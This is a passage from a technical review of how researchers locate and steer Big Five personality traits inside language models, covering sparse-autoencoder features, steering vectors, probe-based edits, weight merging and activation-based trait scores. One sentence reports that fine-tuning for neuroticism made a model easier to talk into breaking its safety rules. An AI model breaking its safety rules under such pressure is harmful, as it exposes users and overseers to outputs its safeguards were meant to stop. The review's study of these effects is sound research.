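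The intervention also changed 30 per cent of the model's neurons, well over 100,000, and many of them can be only slightly selective. The study used the same 60 items to choose the neurons, set their values and test the result, so the success rates may be overestimates.

Even full control of the label would not give control of personality. Half of the BFI-2's items are reverse-scored. "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet" both count as extraversion items, so a neuron that scores well here responds to the subject of extraversion, whether the statement describes high or low extraversion. Raising its activation should make the model more likely to say that a sentence is about extraversion, but there is no reason to expect it to make the model outgoing. Harada and Hamada say that they study this kind of recognition, and they use it to explain why they found trait information so early in the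 model, while studies of persona-driven replies find it in later layers.

### Splitting activations into sparse features

Neurons are awkward units because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a single concept may be spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find a better set of parts. It turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of feature values *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds *h* from the list:

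*f* = σ(*W h* + *b*)

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*

*W*, *b* and *c* are learned numbers, and σ sets negative values to zero. Each feature *i* has a decoder vector *d*ᵢ, a direction in the residual stream. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature values.

The penalty produces the sparseness. For example, an autoencoder might have three features with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (3, 4) using the first two features with values of 3 and 4, which sum to 7, or the third alone with a value of 5. The penalty is lower for the single feature, so training favours it. If (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for a recognisable concept, the autoencoder has isolated that concept.

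Training an autoencoder for a large model takes a lot of compute, so studies of personality use ones that other groups have published. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Personality Traits of LLMs through Latent Features Steering*, used published autoencoders for two Gemma models to find features for a person's background rather than for traits. To find a feature for poverty, for example, they had GPT-4o write phrases such as "Struggling financially" and kept features that were active on these phrases but inactive on descriptions of wealth. For trait-like tendencies such as assertiveness, they used ordinary contrast directions because, in their view, no single feature defines a trait like agreeableness. Adding background features changed scores on TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test for language models, by up to 52.5 points in the 2-billion-weight model but by at most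 7.1 points in the 9-billion-weight model.

Two studies from 2026 did look for features of the Big Five traits themselves. Both used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with 32 layers.

### One feature per trait

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, wanted a single feature that could push a trait either way. For each trait they generated 500 pairs of sentences that share a situation and differ in the reaction. At a karaoke night, one person picks upbeat songs and gets others to join in, while the other watches and sings a few songs at leisure. The procedure is:

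1. Run each sentence through the model and encode every token with the autoencoder.
2. For each feature, keep the highest value it reaches anywhere in the sentence.
3. Count the sentences of each kind in which the feature is active. Keep it if the counts differ by more than 80 and it is active in at least 20% of one kind.
4. Steer with each remaining feature at strengths from −5 to 5 while the model answers open-ended questions. Keep the feature only if the answers shift steadily along the trait.

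The steering vector is the feature's decoder vector multiplied by the feature's highest activation on the autoencoder's training data, so that a given steering strength is roughly comparable across features.

Step 4 eliminates most candidates. Three psychologists reviewed the answers for 723 features and accepted 138. A judge model accepted 286, but the psychologists accepted only 103 of those, so nearly two-thirds of the judge's list was wrong by their standard.

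Zhang and colleagues then steered the model with one accepted feature per trait and gave it the TRAIT test. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that were high on the trait when they steered or prompted the model to raise the trait, followed by the percentage when they did so to lower it.

| Trait | No change | Sparse feature | Mean difference | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71 | 78 / 63 | 81 / 42 | 76 / 61 |
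| Conscientiousness | 87 | 90 / 83 | 72 / 76 | 86 / 82 |
| Extraversion | 45 | 66 / 40 | 30 / 14 | 57 / 21 |
| Neuroticism | 21 | 44 / 10 | 93 / 13 | 22 / 13 |
| Openness | 52 | 54 / 52 | 61 / 35 | 62 / 40 |

The single features moved every score in the intended direction, and at least 94% of the answers remained valid. The mean difference covered a much wider range than the sparse feature for agreeableness and openness, but it lowered extraversion with either sign. Its score of 93 for neuroticism means little because only 14% of the answers were valid (in one, the model repeatedly said that it felt stuck). The comparison is not quite fair, because Zhang and colleagues chose the strength for their features by experiment but took the strength for the mean difference from earlier work, where it had suited other models and behaviours. A lower strength might have kept more of the answers valid.

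Some of these features are also hard to interpret. The extraversion feature is most active on words such as "energy", "enthusiasm" and "lively", so it could be a feature for upbeat vocabulary. The conscientiousness feature is most active on full stops, but in a reworded version of the dataset it was active in 349 of the conscientious sentences and only 20 of the others, which presumably also end in full stops. The model may be storing a summary of the sentence at the full stop, which a list of top words would not show.

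### Many features at once

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, added many features together. They had the model write 12,000 Facebook-style status updates at nine levels of each trait. They then averaged the activations for levels 7 to 9 and for levels 1 to 3, encoded the two averages with a 32,768-feature autoencoder at layer 19, and ranked the features by the difference.

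The order of these operations matters. Suppose a feature's raw values on four texts, before σ removes the negatives, are −1, −1, −1 and 3. Encoding each text and then averaging gives 0.75, while averaging first and then encoding gives 0. Encoding the averages thus tends to miss features that are strongly active on only a few texts, as sparse features are supposed to be.

Courtis and Hu added the vectors of features that rise with the trait and subtracted those of features that fall, weighting each vector by how much its feature rose or fell. They used a grid search to choose the number of features and the steering strengths, balancing expression of the trait against accuracy on a general knowledge test. The search selected 9 rising and 4 falling features for extraversion, and 18 and 21 for conscientiousness. For openness, it selected 25 rising features, the most that the initial search allowed,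 so the best number may be higher.

Judges then read a steered and an unsteered journal entry and picked the one that showed more of the trait. A result counted as correct only if they picked the steered entry more than 80% of the time, so getting 50% of results correct is well above chance.

| Trait | Correct, judge models | Correct, humans |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
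| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

Some of the printed excerpts fit their traits better than others. The conscientious writer finds spreadsheets soothing, which seems to fit, but the extraverted writer describes a blog as a world of their own and mentions no other people. When Courtis and Hu raised the strength for neuroticism, money worries appeared at 10, and by 30 the text had become gibberish about an assistant's thoughts. They caution that producing the language of a trait doesn't mean the model has more of the trait in the psychological sense.

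All four studies of the Big Five above had weak results for openness, whether they used neurons or sparse features. Courtis and Hu suggest that language models may already be so open that their openness can't increase much. That doesn't fit well with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which the same model scored 52 on openness without steering and a prompt could move it to 62 or 40. The model can evidently enact more or less openness, but these methods aren't finding the parts responsible, perhaps because too many features each contribute a little.

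### Why a feature that responds may not produce

Zhang and colleagues describe a feature that distinguished conscientious sentences from others but failed to steer the model. Feature 7508 at layer 23 was active in 88% of the conscientious sentences and only 10% of the others. Yet at every strength from −5 to 5, the model's response was that it would remain calm and focused in a complex situation. Even if the model was already as conscientious as it could be, steering downwards should have had an effect.

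In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that detect something in the input from features that drive the output. For each feature, they identified the vocabulary words its decoder vector points to and computed two scores. The input score is high if the feature is active on those words, and the output score is high if raising the feature makes the model more likely to write them. In two Gemma models, few features scored high on both. A layer 8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and pushing it hard made the model repeat "school", as though it had just read "primary". A layer 22 feature for hair had a low input score and a high output score, and raising it moderately produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair.

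Input features were common in the first half of the model and output features in the last third. This would explain why a feature can activate on conscientious text without making the model produce it, but depth alone doesn't explain the personality results. The five features that Zhang and colleagues used successfully are in layers 6 to 13, where output scores should be low, and the one that failed is in layer 23. The output score may not suit traits well, because conscientiousness can show in almost any words, whereas a topic like hair has a few obvious ones. An early feature may also work by affecting many later layers. Deng and colleagues found a similar mismatch in neurons, where most of the personality neurons were in the deeper layers but those in the middle layers had the greatest effect.

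Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores makes steering two to three times as effective. They get this figure by comparing their results with the scores an earlier benchmark published for sparse features. Filtering raised the score of their own features from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Prompting the model instead scored about 1.07.

Another likely reason is redundancy, since one concept often splits into several features, each active on part of the relevant text. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features with the highest contrast scores is not the best method, and suggests adding features whose vectors lie close to a probe's direction. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) use the arrangement of the decoder vectors to predict how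 hard one must push a feature to get a fixed effect. The rank correlation reached 0.55 in absolute value, which is strong enough to help narrow a list of features but too weak to replace a steering test.

Redundancy also means that a feature with no effect on its own may still matter. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*) suppressed three features in Qwen3-1.7B that were all active when the model wrote about its own interests. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but suppressing all three turned some of these answers into grammatical text filled with placeholder words.

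They also found that a feature's effect can change with the steering strength. The texts that most activated one feature suggested that it represented the model's disclaimers about being an AI. At a moderate positive strength, the model replaced these disclaimers with replies in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these replies were fully coherent. Someone who tested only one strength would have named the feature differently depending on which strength they chose.

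To test whether such effects come from the feature or just from the strength of the steering, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered with random vectors that distorted the residual stream by the same amount. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed, but in only 6 of 2,400 with random vectors. The random vectors still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. The usual checks for broken text, which look for loops and odd lengths, can miss this kind of damage completely. A study of trait features therefore needs a random vector for comparison and a measure of vocabulary, or it may mistake a narrower range of words for a personality trait.

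## Inducing a trait by changing activations during generation

To induce a trait, a researcher steers the model along the trait's direction at a chosen layer while it writes:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*

The later layers then process the changed vector as usual. The weights and the prompt stay the same, and setting the steering strength α to zero restores the original model. A negative α pushes towards the opposite pole. If *v* is (1.5, 2) and a token's activation is (2, 1), a strength of 1 changes the activation to (3.5, 3) and a strength of −1 changes it to (0.5, −1).

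The researcher has to choose which layer to change, at which tokens, and how strongly. Published studies disagree about whether steering works better than telling the model which character to play, and differences in these choices probably explain a good part of the disagreement.

### Choosing the layer and the tokens

A vector added in the first few layers can disturb the model's basic processing of words, while one added near the end leaves few layers to turn it into different behaviour. Blas and colleagues tried every layer of 14 models and found that steering generally worked best near the middle. In Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, the best layer was 14 for raising conscientiousness and 13 for lowering it. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* finds no layer that is best for all models, even with the same list of traits. It is therefore sensible to start searching near the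 middle, but the search has to be repeated for each new model.

One can also steer several layers at once. The residual stream carries every addition forward, so the additions accumulate and each must be smaller. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, steered four models towards emotions and the Big Five traits. With vectors of length 1, useful strengths were about 1 to 8 when they steered a few neighbouring layers, and about 0.2 to 0.8 when they steered all layers.

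Steering every layer also made the model inconsistent. With one vector added at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 72.7% of the open-ended answers expressed the target emotion, but the model picked that emotion only 1.7% of the time when asked to choose its current emotion from a list. A different vector, added only at layers 16 and 17, scored 74.6% and 98.6% on the same two tests.

The main options are to change activations at the tokens of the prompt, the reply or both. Blas and colleagues changed them only in the reply, so the vector could not alter how the model processed its instructions. They tested changing activations at every token, every second token, every third and every fourth. Changing every token had the strongest effect in all the models, followed by every second token.

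### Signs of too much strength

As α rises, the trait usually becomes more obvious, but the text eventually starts to break down. The model may repeat itself, write ungrammatically or stop answering the question. A judge model that rates only the trait can miss these problems and score the broken text higher. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues raised the strength of one all-layer vector from 0.55 to 0.80, the share of answers with the target emotion rose from 72.7% to 92.4%. However, fluency fell from 4.5 to 2.4 out of 5, and coherence from 4.0 to 1.7.

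Researchers therefore raise the strength until the text fails a quality test. Blas and colleagues used a small classifier that scores grammatical acceptability from 0 to 1, and stopped when any of these happened:

- The average score fell below 95% of the unsteered model's average.
- More than 5% of the replies scored below 90% of that average.
- The answers to both of their tests stayed word for word the same for three steps in a row.

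A grammar classifier catches only some of the damage. In the essay on *Finding Nemo* that Blas and colleagues print, the fish Dory is "optimistic, friendly, and optimistic", and a fish who is also a diver rescues Nemo's father. These sentences are grammatical, but they suggest that the model is losing track of the content. (The essay was an unusually hard case, because the researchers switched between three vectors partway through and had to adjust the strengths by hand.)

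The quality threshold also affects how effective a method appears. Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded settings with an average fluency below 4 out of 5, while another group discussed later in this section set the limit at 3.5. A team that accepts worse text can use a higher strength, so it will tend to report a larger effect on the trait.

### A unit for strength

A strength of 5 means nothing unless one knows how long the vector is. Take the two means from the earlier example, (4, 2) for high extraversion and (1, −2) for low. The difference between them is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 0). There are at least three ways to define one unit:

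| Unit | One unit adds | Units from the midpoint to the high mean |
|---|---|---|
| Whole difference | (3, 4) | 0.5 |
| Vector of length 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.5 |
| Half the difference | (1.5, 2) | 1 |

Blas and colleagues use half the difference between the high and low means, so adding one unit moves an activation from the midpoint to the high mean, and subtracting one unit moves it to the low mean.

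Measuring strength in half-differences makes it easier to compare layers. Activations tend to grow as each layer adds its update, so suppose that the means at a later layer are ten times as far apart, at (40, 20) and (10, −20). Getting from the midpoint to the high mean now takes 25 units of length 1, but still one half-difference. A search that tries length-1 vectors at strengths up to 8 would reach 3.2 half-differences at the first layer and 0.32 at the later one. A researcher might then conclude that the later layer does not respond to steering, when the search had hardly moved the activations there. Blas and colleagues warn that the best setting can be tens of thousands of length-1 units away.

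The half-difference makes strengths comparable, but it does not show which strengths are natural. The best strength for conscientiousness in Qwen3-1.7B was 9 in both directions. In the two-number example, moving 9 units from the midpoint leads to (16, 18), far beyond the high mean of (4, 2). The most effective steering thus seems to push activations well past where ordinary trait-related text puts them. Success at such strengths shows what the model can be made to write, but it is weak evidence of where the model's activations normally lie.

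### Six vectors in fourteen models

Blas, Jia and Ferrara ran the most thorough search for good settings so far, using models from the Llama, Gemma, Olmo and Qwen families. For each model and each Big Five trait, they built six kinds of vector from the same 1,000 first-person statements. Five were computed on the yes/no answers, four with logistic probes and one as a mean difference. The sixth was a mean difference computed on the statements themselves. They tested each vector at every layer and in both directions, raising the strength in whole steps until the text failed the fluency rules.

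At every step, the model took two tests. One was a 120-item questionnaire that it could answer only with a letter from A to E. The other was a situational judgment test made up of short scenarios, which GPT-5.1 had written based on the questionnaire items. Each scenario ended with a question such as "What would you do?" The model's reply began with "I would" and was limited to 64 tokens, or about 50 words.

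A vector won a comparison if it moved the score further in the intended direction than the other five. There were 560 comparisons, one for each combination of model, trait, direction and token spacing.

| Vector | Wins, situations | Wins, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, statements | 89.5% | 47.3% |
| Mean difference, yes/no | 1.2% | 28.6% |
| Four probes, yes/no | 0.5% to 2.1% | 19.1% to 27.7% |

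The questionnaire column adds up to well over 100% because ties were common and counted as wins. When the researchers lowered conscientiousness in Qwen3-1.7B, all six vectors brought the questionnaire score down to 2.8, but their scores in the situations ranged from 1.4 to 3.4. Judged only by a questionnaire with one-letter answers, the vectors would have looked nearly identical.

The mean difference built from statements did best because of the text it used, since the yes/no mean difference did about as badly as the probes. Blas and colleagues built no probe vectors from the statements, so the experiment cannot show whether a probe would have done just as well with the same text.

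The scoring method also favoured the winning vector. Using GPT-5.1 to rate every reply in such a large search would have cost too much, so the researchers scored the replies with a classifier trained on the 1,000 statements. The classifier gives higher scores to replies that resemble those statements, and the winning vector pushes the model towards writing them. Blas and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier is biased and used GPT-5.1 for their later comparison with prompting. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's scores work out at 9.6 out of 10 overall, while GPT-5.1 gave 9.1, so the bias did not create the effect, though it may have widened the gap between the vectors.

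### Steering against persona prompts

For the comparison with prompting, Blas and colleagues used an established set of persona prompts, each a paragraph describing someone high or low on one trait. The extraverted one, for example, describes a "very friendly and gregarious person". GPT-5.1 rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score per model:

score = average over the five traits of (rating when raising the trait + 6 − rating when lowering it)

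The maximum score is 10. A method with no effect scores 6 because it gets the same rating in both directions, so the useful range is 6 to 10.

| Model | Persona prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9.0 | 7.5 |

Steering beat the persona prompts in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. These percentages understate the gains. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the 16.4% gain is a rise from 1.3 to 2.5 points above no effect, nearly double the prompt's effect.

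All three failures were Gemma models. In the smallest, Gemma-3-1B, only one of the ten combinations of trait and direction, raising agreeableness, gave a valid result. Blas and colleagues left this model out of further analysis and do not know why steering failed.

Combining the persona prompt with the vector worked best in 13 of the 14 models. The combination scored 5.6% to 21.9% higher than the prompt alone and 3.3% to 26.7% higher than steering alone. Frising and Balcells found that a few words describing a character overrode the steering vector, but in their work the description and the vector sometimes pushed the model in opposite directions, whereas here they always pushed it in the same direction.

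The comparison favored the vectors, though. The researchers ran a large search for the best layer and strength for each model, trait and direction, but used one fixed prompt per trait and direction. They report no separate set of situations for the final comparison, so they probably tuned the vectors on the test situations. Some of the prompts also look easy to improve. The one for low openness repeatedly says that the character avoids risks and likes to stay in the background, which sounds as much like introversion. A fairer comparison would run a similar search for the best prompts and then test both methods on new situations.

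The short replies are another limitation, because a vector that works for 50 words may produce repetitive text over 500. The study also did not measure how steering affected the models' performance on other tasks.

### A nearly straight dose response

For steering to give graded control over a trait, equal steps in α should produce roughly equal steps in the trait. Blas and colleagues took the best layer for each trait and direction in 13 models and tested ten evenly spaced strengths, from zero to the best one. They fitted a straight line to each of the 130 resulting curves and computed R², the share of the variation in scores that the line explains. R² was at least 0.75 for 96% of the curves, at least 0.85 for 89% and at least 0.95 for 48%.

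Adjusting the strength therefore controls the trait reasonably well. "Linear" is a slightly too strong description, since a gentle S-shaped curve can also have an R² above 0.85. The result also covers only strengths up to the best one.

The other four traits moved as well. Of the 520 curves for non-target traits, 56% had an R² of at least 0.75. The average absolute correlation between the target trait and the others was 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Gemma-3-12B. These correlations show how consistently the other traits moved with the target, but not how far they moved.

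Some of this movement is expected, because the Big Five are correlated in people too. Conscientious people, for example, tend to be more agreeable and less neurotic. Steering reproduced the link between conscientiousness and agreeableness in 10 of the 13 models, but the link between conscientiousness and low neuroticism in only one. The vectors therefore do not simply reproduce the human pattern, and a study that steers one trait should score all five.

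### Why an earlier study favoured prompting

Banayeeanzade and colleagues, including Blas and Ferrara, had reached the opposite conclusion a few months earlier. They compared prompts, fine-tuning and steering vectors on three measures of personality: a questionnaire, GPT-4o's ratings of responses to open-ended situations, and a classifier trained on essays by people whose traits were known. Prompting was the strongest method overall across the five traits.

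The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. For extraversion, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on the situations and the essay classifier. Steering did worse than prompting mainly on the questionnaire, especially when they changed all the layers. A drawback of the best prompts was that those with examples of extraverted statements made the model score 5 out of 5 on nearly every situation, so its behaviour hardly varied.

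Blas and colleagues attribute the earlier result to how Banayeeanzade and colleagues searched for settings. That search used vectors of length 1 and a limited set of strengths, so it could have missed better settings, particularly in layers where the means are far apart. Blas and colleagues used the half-difference unit and an open-ended search to address this.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not simply stop too early in the layers they steered, because they report that text quality fell quickly as the strength rose. The two studies also differed in several other ways:

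- The earlier study added the vector to all tokens, including the prompt, and the later one only to the reply.
- The later study chose a separate layer for each trait and direction.
- The later study used different statements and shorter replies.
- The earlier study's strongest prompts contained examples, and the later study did not test prompts of that kind.

Blas and colleagues describe their result as overturning the earlier one. A safer conclusion is that well-tuned steering beats a standard descriptive prompt in most small models when the replies are short. Nobody has yet compared such steering with a prompt tuned with equal effort.

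### Adjusting the change to each token

The standard rule adds the same vector to every token, even if the activation already lies far out on the trait. Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, let a probe decide how much to add. They trained a linear probe at every layer to tell whether a model was answering as an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic character. While the model writes, the method checks every new token at every layer. If the probe already assigns the activation to the target trait, the method leaves it alone. If not, the method moves the activation just far enough for the probe to give the target a chosen probability *p*:

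change = (logit(*p*) − *b* − *w* · *h*) × *w* / |*w*|²

Here *w* and *b* are the probe's weights and constant, and logit(*p*) is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Suppose *w* is (3, 4), *b* is −15 and the activation is (2, 1). The probe's raw score is 10 − 15 = −5, which corresponds to a probability of less than 1%. A target of 90% needs a raw score of 2.2, so the shortfall is 7.2. Dividing this by |*w*|², which is 25, and multiplying by *w* gives a change of about (0.86, 1.15). An activation closer to the boundary would get a smaller change.

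Ju and colleagues tested this on a hard task in which the prompt asked for one personality and the edit aimed for another. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for an extraverted opinion of Murano, a Venetian island, and edited its activations towards neuroticism, the reply described the island as "the epitome of Venetian anxiety" and included sighs and gulps. It also contained "gaudy, gaudy, gaudy", possibly a sign that the edit was rather strong.

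A classifier then judged which personality the replies expressed. The results depended heavily on the pair of traits. Changing agreeable replies into neurotic ones worked in 45% of cases in Llama-2-7B and 49% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which isn't trained to follow instructions. Changing neurotic replies into agreeable ones worked in at most 3.3% of cases in any of the three models. Putting examples of the target personality in the prompt worked better for this change, succeeding in 7% to 13% of cases.

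Ju and colleagues attribute the difficult pairs to distance, since neurotic and agreeable replies lie far apart in the middle layers, with extraverted ones between them. But the distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why one conversion works almost half the time and the reverse hardly ever does. The instruction to be neurotic may be harder to override. Even when a probe detects the target trait at every layer, the reply may not express it. Harada and Hamada found much the same when they changed neurons.

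The method reduced general knowledge only slightly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the score of the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B fell from 64.8% to between 63.2% and 63.5%. However, generating a reply took about three times as long because the method checks every layer for every token.

### Choosing a layer for each prompt

The best layer may depend on the prompt as well as on the model. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, combine a fixed layer for each trait with one that changes from prompt to prompt:

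1. Compute a mean-difference direction for the trait at every layer, and merge these into one direction, giving more weight to layers that separate high from low text well.
2. On neutral prompts, add a tiny amount of the direction at each layer in turn, and measure how much the probabilities of the next token change. The layer with the largest change becomes the trait's fixed layer.
3. For each new prompt, run a similar test and pick the layer that responds most.
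4. Steer at both layers, with a weight of 0.8 for the fixed layer and 0.2 for the one picked for the prompt.

The steering strength was raised as far as possible while keeping average fluency at 3.5 out of 5 or above, which gave strengths between 4 and 12. In Llama-3-8B, extraversion rose from 2.7 to 4.5 with positive steering and fell to 1.5 with negative steering. Averaged over the Big Five, the gap between the two directions was 2.64 points on a five-point scale. The gap was smallest for openness, at 1.2 points. Some settings still fell below the fluency limit, including high neuroticism in Llama-3-8B (3.4) and high extraversion in Gemma-3-4B (3.2).

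Steering at both layers separated high from low more than steering at either one alone, but it's less clear why. Some of the gain could come from steering at two layers instead of one, whichever layers they are. The selection test also measures only how much the output changes, not whether it changes towards the trait, so a layer where the vector causes confusion would score well.

Bhandari and colleagues also tested how steering affected other abilities. At a strength of 4, the lowest in their range, Llama-3-8B's MMLU accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original 69.3%. At the same strength, accuracy on a set of harder science questions fell from 84% to 78% when they lowered openness or raised extraversion. They call overall performance stable, which is fair for MMLU but understates a six-point drop at the lowest strength.

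### Prompting, light fine-tuning and steering

A researcher could also train the model to have the trait. Light fine-tuning keeps the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones on examples of the trait, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole model. Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared it with prompting and steering on all five traits in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They used the same contrasting responses, showing high and low levels of each trait, for every method so that differences in material would not favour one. They also measured how each method changed the models' knowledge, performance on multi-step tasks and demographic bias.

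Light fine-tuning matched the target trait most strongly but made the models worse at other tasks, while prompting produced a strong match with very little loss in performance on those tasks. Handa and colleagues call steering competitive and recommend it as a lightweight alternative to fine-tuning because one can switch it on or off while the model runs. Openness was again the hardest trait to induce, and agreeableness responded least to prompting. The models may have already been agreeable, leaving little room for an increase. Banayeeanzade and colleagues noticed this ceiling effect in their models.

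But the ranking depends on the test. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that fine-tuned models did well on the questionnaire but worse on open-ended situations and in writing style. A fine-tuned model may have learned which answers an extravert gives without learning to write like one. Anyone who compares the three methods on a questionnaire alone is likely to overrate fine-tuning.

The methods also differed in their side effects. In the same study, steering towards agreeableness made a model agree more with stereotypes, and steering towards conscientiousness made its language less toxic. Fine-tuning for neuroticism made a model easier to talk into breaking its safety rules. Safety checks on a prompted character therefore don't apply to a steered version of it.

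Unlike prompting, steering also works poorly for imitating particular public figures. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes work by Bas and Novak in which vectors were very effective for traits, but steering toward public figures was difficult and often made the text less coherent. The survey attributes this to the knowledge that imitating a public figure requires, such as facts about the person's life, which a vector is poorly suited to supply.

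For most purposes, a prompt is the obvious first choice because it needs no access to the weights and can describe any character. Steering is worth the extra work when the researcher needs fine control over the trait's intensity, wants to change the trait partway through a reply, or is testing whether a direction inside the model affects its behaviour, which cannot be tested with a prompt.

### Writing the trait into the weights

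A steering vector works only while someone's code is adding it. To make a trait permanent, one can move the same idea from activations to weights. In model merging, a researcher fine-tunes a copy of the model on text that expresses the trait, subtracts the original weights from the new ones, and adds a multiple of the difference to a model:

weights ← weights + λ × (trait-tuned weights − original weights)

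The multiplier λ serves the same purpose as α. Bhandari and colleagues report that Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) used merging to vary personality traits continuously and to transfer them to models for other languages and for images. Control weakened when they merged all five traits, because the weight changes interfered with each other.

Another approach steers the model during training so that it later shows the trait without steering. In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This cannot strengthen a behaviour that never appears in the answers. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by steering the model while it generates the answers. It computes a mean-difference vector from 200 pairs of contrasting answers, then has the model answer each question at steering strengths such as −0.3, −0.15,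 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The reward is the score for a correct answer plus a bonus proportional to the strength. The training updates the model without the vector, so the model gradually learns to give the steered kind of answer on its own.

They tried this on Qwen3-4B with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model's score for how expert its explanations sound rose from 26.3 to 64.3 when they trained it to write for experts, and fell to 12.4 when they trained it to write for beginners. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers moved the score only to 45.0 and 21.4, respectively. Accuracy rose from 44.0% to about 75% in both directions. The vector kept working as training changed the weights, so they never had to recompute it.

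None of the behaviours in that study was a Big Five trait. The others were confidence, brevity and resistance to misleading statements in the prompt. There is no obvious reason the method would fail for extraversion, but the vector would have to isolate the trait, because the bonus depends on the strength at which the researchers applied the vector and not on what the model wrote. If a vector for shyness also contained stammering, the training would reward both and train the stammer into the weights.

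## Turning activations into a trait score

Projecting a model's activations onto a trait direction gives a number that needs a reference scale before it can be read as a trait score. Someone who gets 14 on the Mini-IPIP6 extraversion scale is slightly above the midpoint, because the scale runs from 4 to 20 for everybody. Projections have no such fixed range, so a projection of 14 could be high or low, and it can't be compared directly with a 14 from another layer or model.

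### What a raw projection lacks

A raw projection of zero means only that the activation is at right angles to the trait direction. It need not be neutral on the trait, because where it falls depends on everything else the activations contain. In the earlier two-number example, a projection of zero was on the introverted side.

There is no natural unit either, because activations grow from layer to layer. In one Llama model studied in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026), their average length rose from about 9 to about 942. The same projection could therefore be large in an early layer and negligible in a late one. Dividing the projection by a length helps, but the score depends on whether researchers use the length of the activation or of the trait direction. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model for images and text towards emotions such as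 fear, the activations at layers 22 to 24 had lengths of about 244 to 391, while the emotion directions had lengths of 33 to 59. Moving from the neutral mean to the emotional mean is therefore one unit when divided by the direction's length, but about a seventh of a unit when divided by the activation's length.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered models towards concepts such as Paris. In the Qwen3 family, the raw direction was 12% to 27% as long as the activation, with no clear relation to model size. When they used raw units, a fixed layer and strength, and the probability of the next token as the outcome, larger models seemed easier to steer. Correcting any one of these choices removed the trend, although the data do not rule out a moderate one. Raw projections depend on the same lengths,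 so a ranking of models by raw projection could also be an artefact.

One solution is to rescale the projections using extreme examples. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built an interface that shows people writing a chatbot's instructions which traits to expect. It projects the activation at the last token of the instructions onto vectors for empathy, toxicity and six other traits in Llama-3.2-3B. The range of the projections varied widely between traits, and shorter instructions gave larger values even when they meant the same thing. Karny and colleagues therefore had another model write 50 extreme instructions per trait, from one to five sentences long. They divided positive projections by the highest value from these examples and negative ones by the absolute value of the lowest, which gave a scale from −1 to 1.

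This sets a unit but doesn't move the zero. In the earlier example, the two means projected to 4.0 and −1.0. If those were the extremes, the point halfway between them, 1.5, would score 1.5 / 4.0 = 0.375, and the interface would display a chatbot exactly between the poles as 38% extraverted.

### Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation

Ma, Zhang and Weng set the zero and the unit together in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*. Their method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), finds where a model's ordinary answers lie between its answers as a high scorer and its answers as a low scorer. It then converts that position into points, using a judge model's ratings of the two extremes. For each trait, the steps are:

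1. Write a high, a low and a neutral instruction. For extraversion, the high one might ask for an outgoing, energetic character and the low one for a reserved character who avoids company.
2. Have the model answer the same open-ended questions under each instruction, such as how it would spend a free evening.
3. Have the judge rate the high and low answers from 0 to 100, and average each set to get *s*(high) and *s*(low). The judge does not rate the neutral answers.
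4. Average the activations over each answer and then over each set, to get *h*(high), *h*(low) and *h*(neutral).
5. Project the neutral mean onto the line between the other two:

 *c* = (*h*(neutral) − *h*(low)) · (*h*(high) − *h*(low)) / |*h*(high) − *h*(low)|²

6. If *c* is below 0, set it to 0. If it is above 1, set it to 1. This is called clipping.
7. Interpolate between the two ratings:

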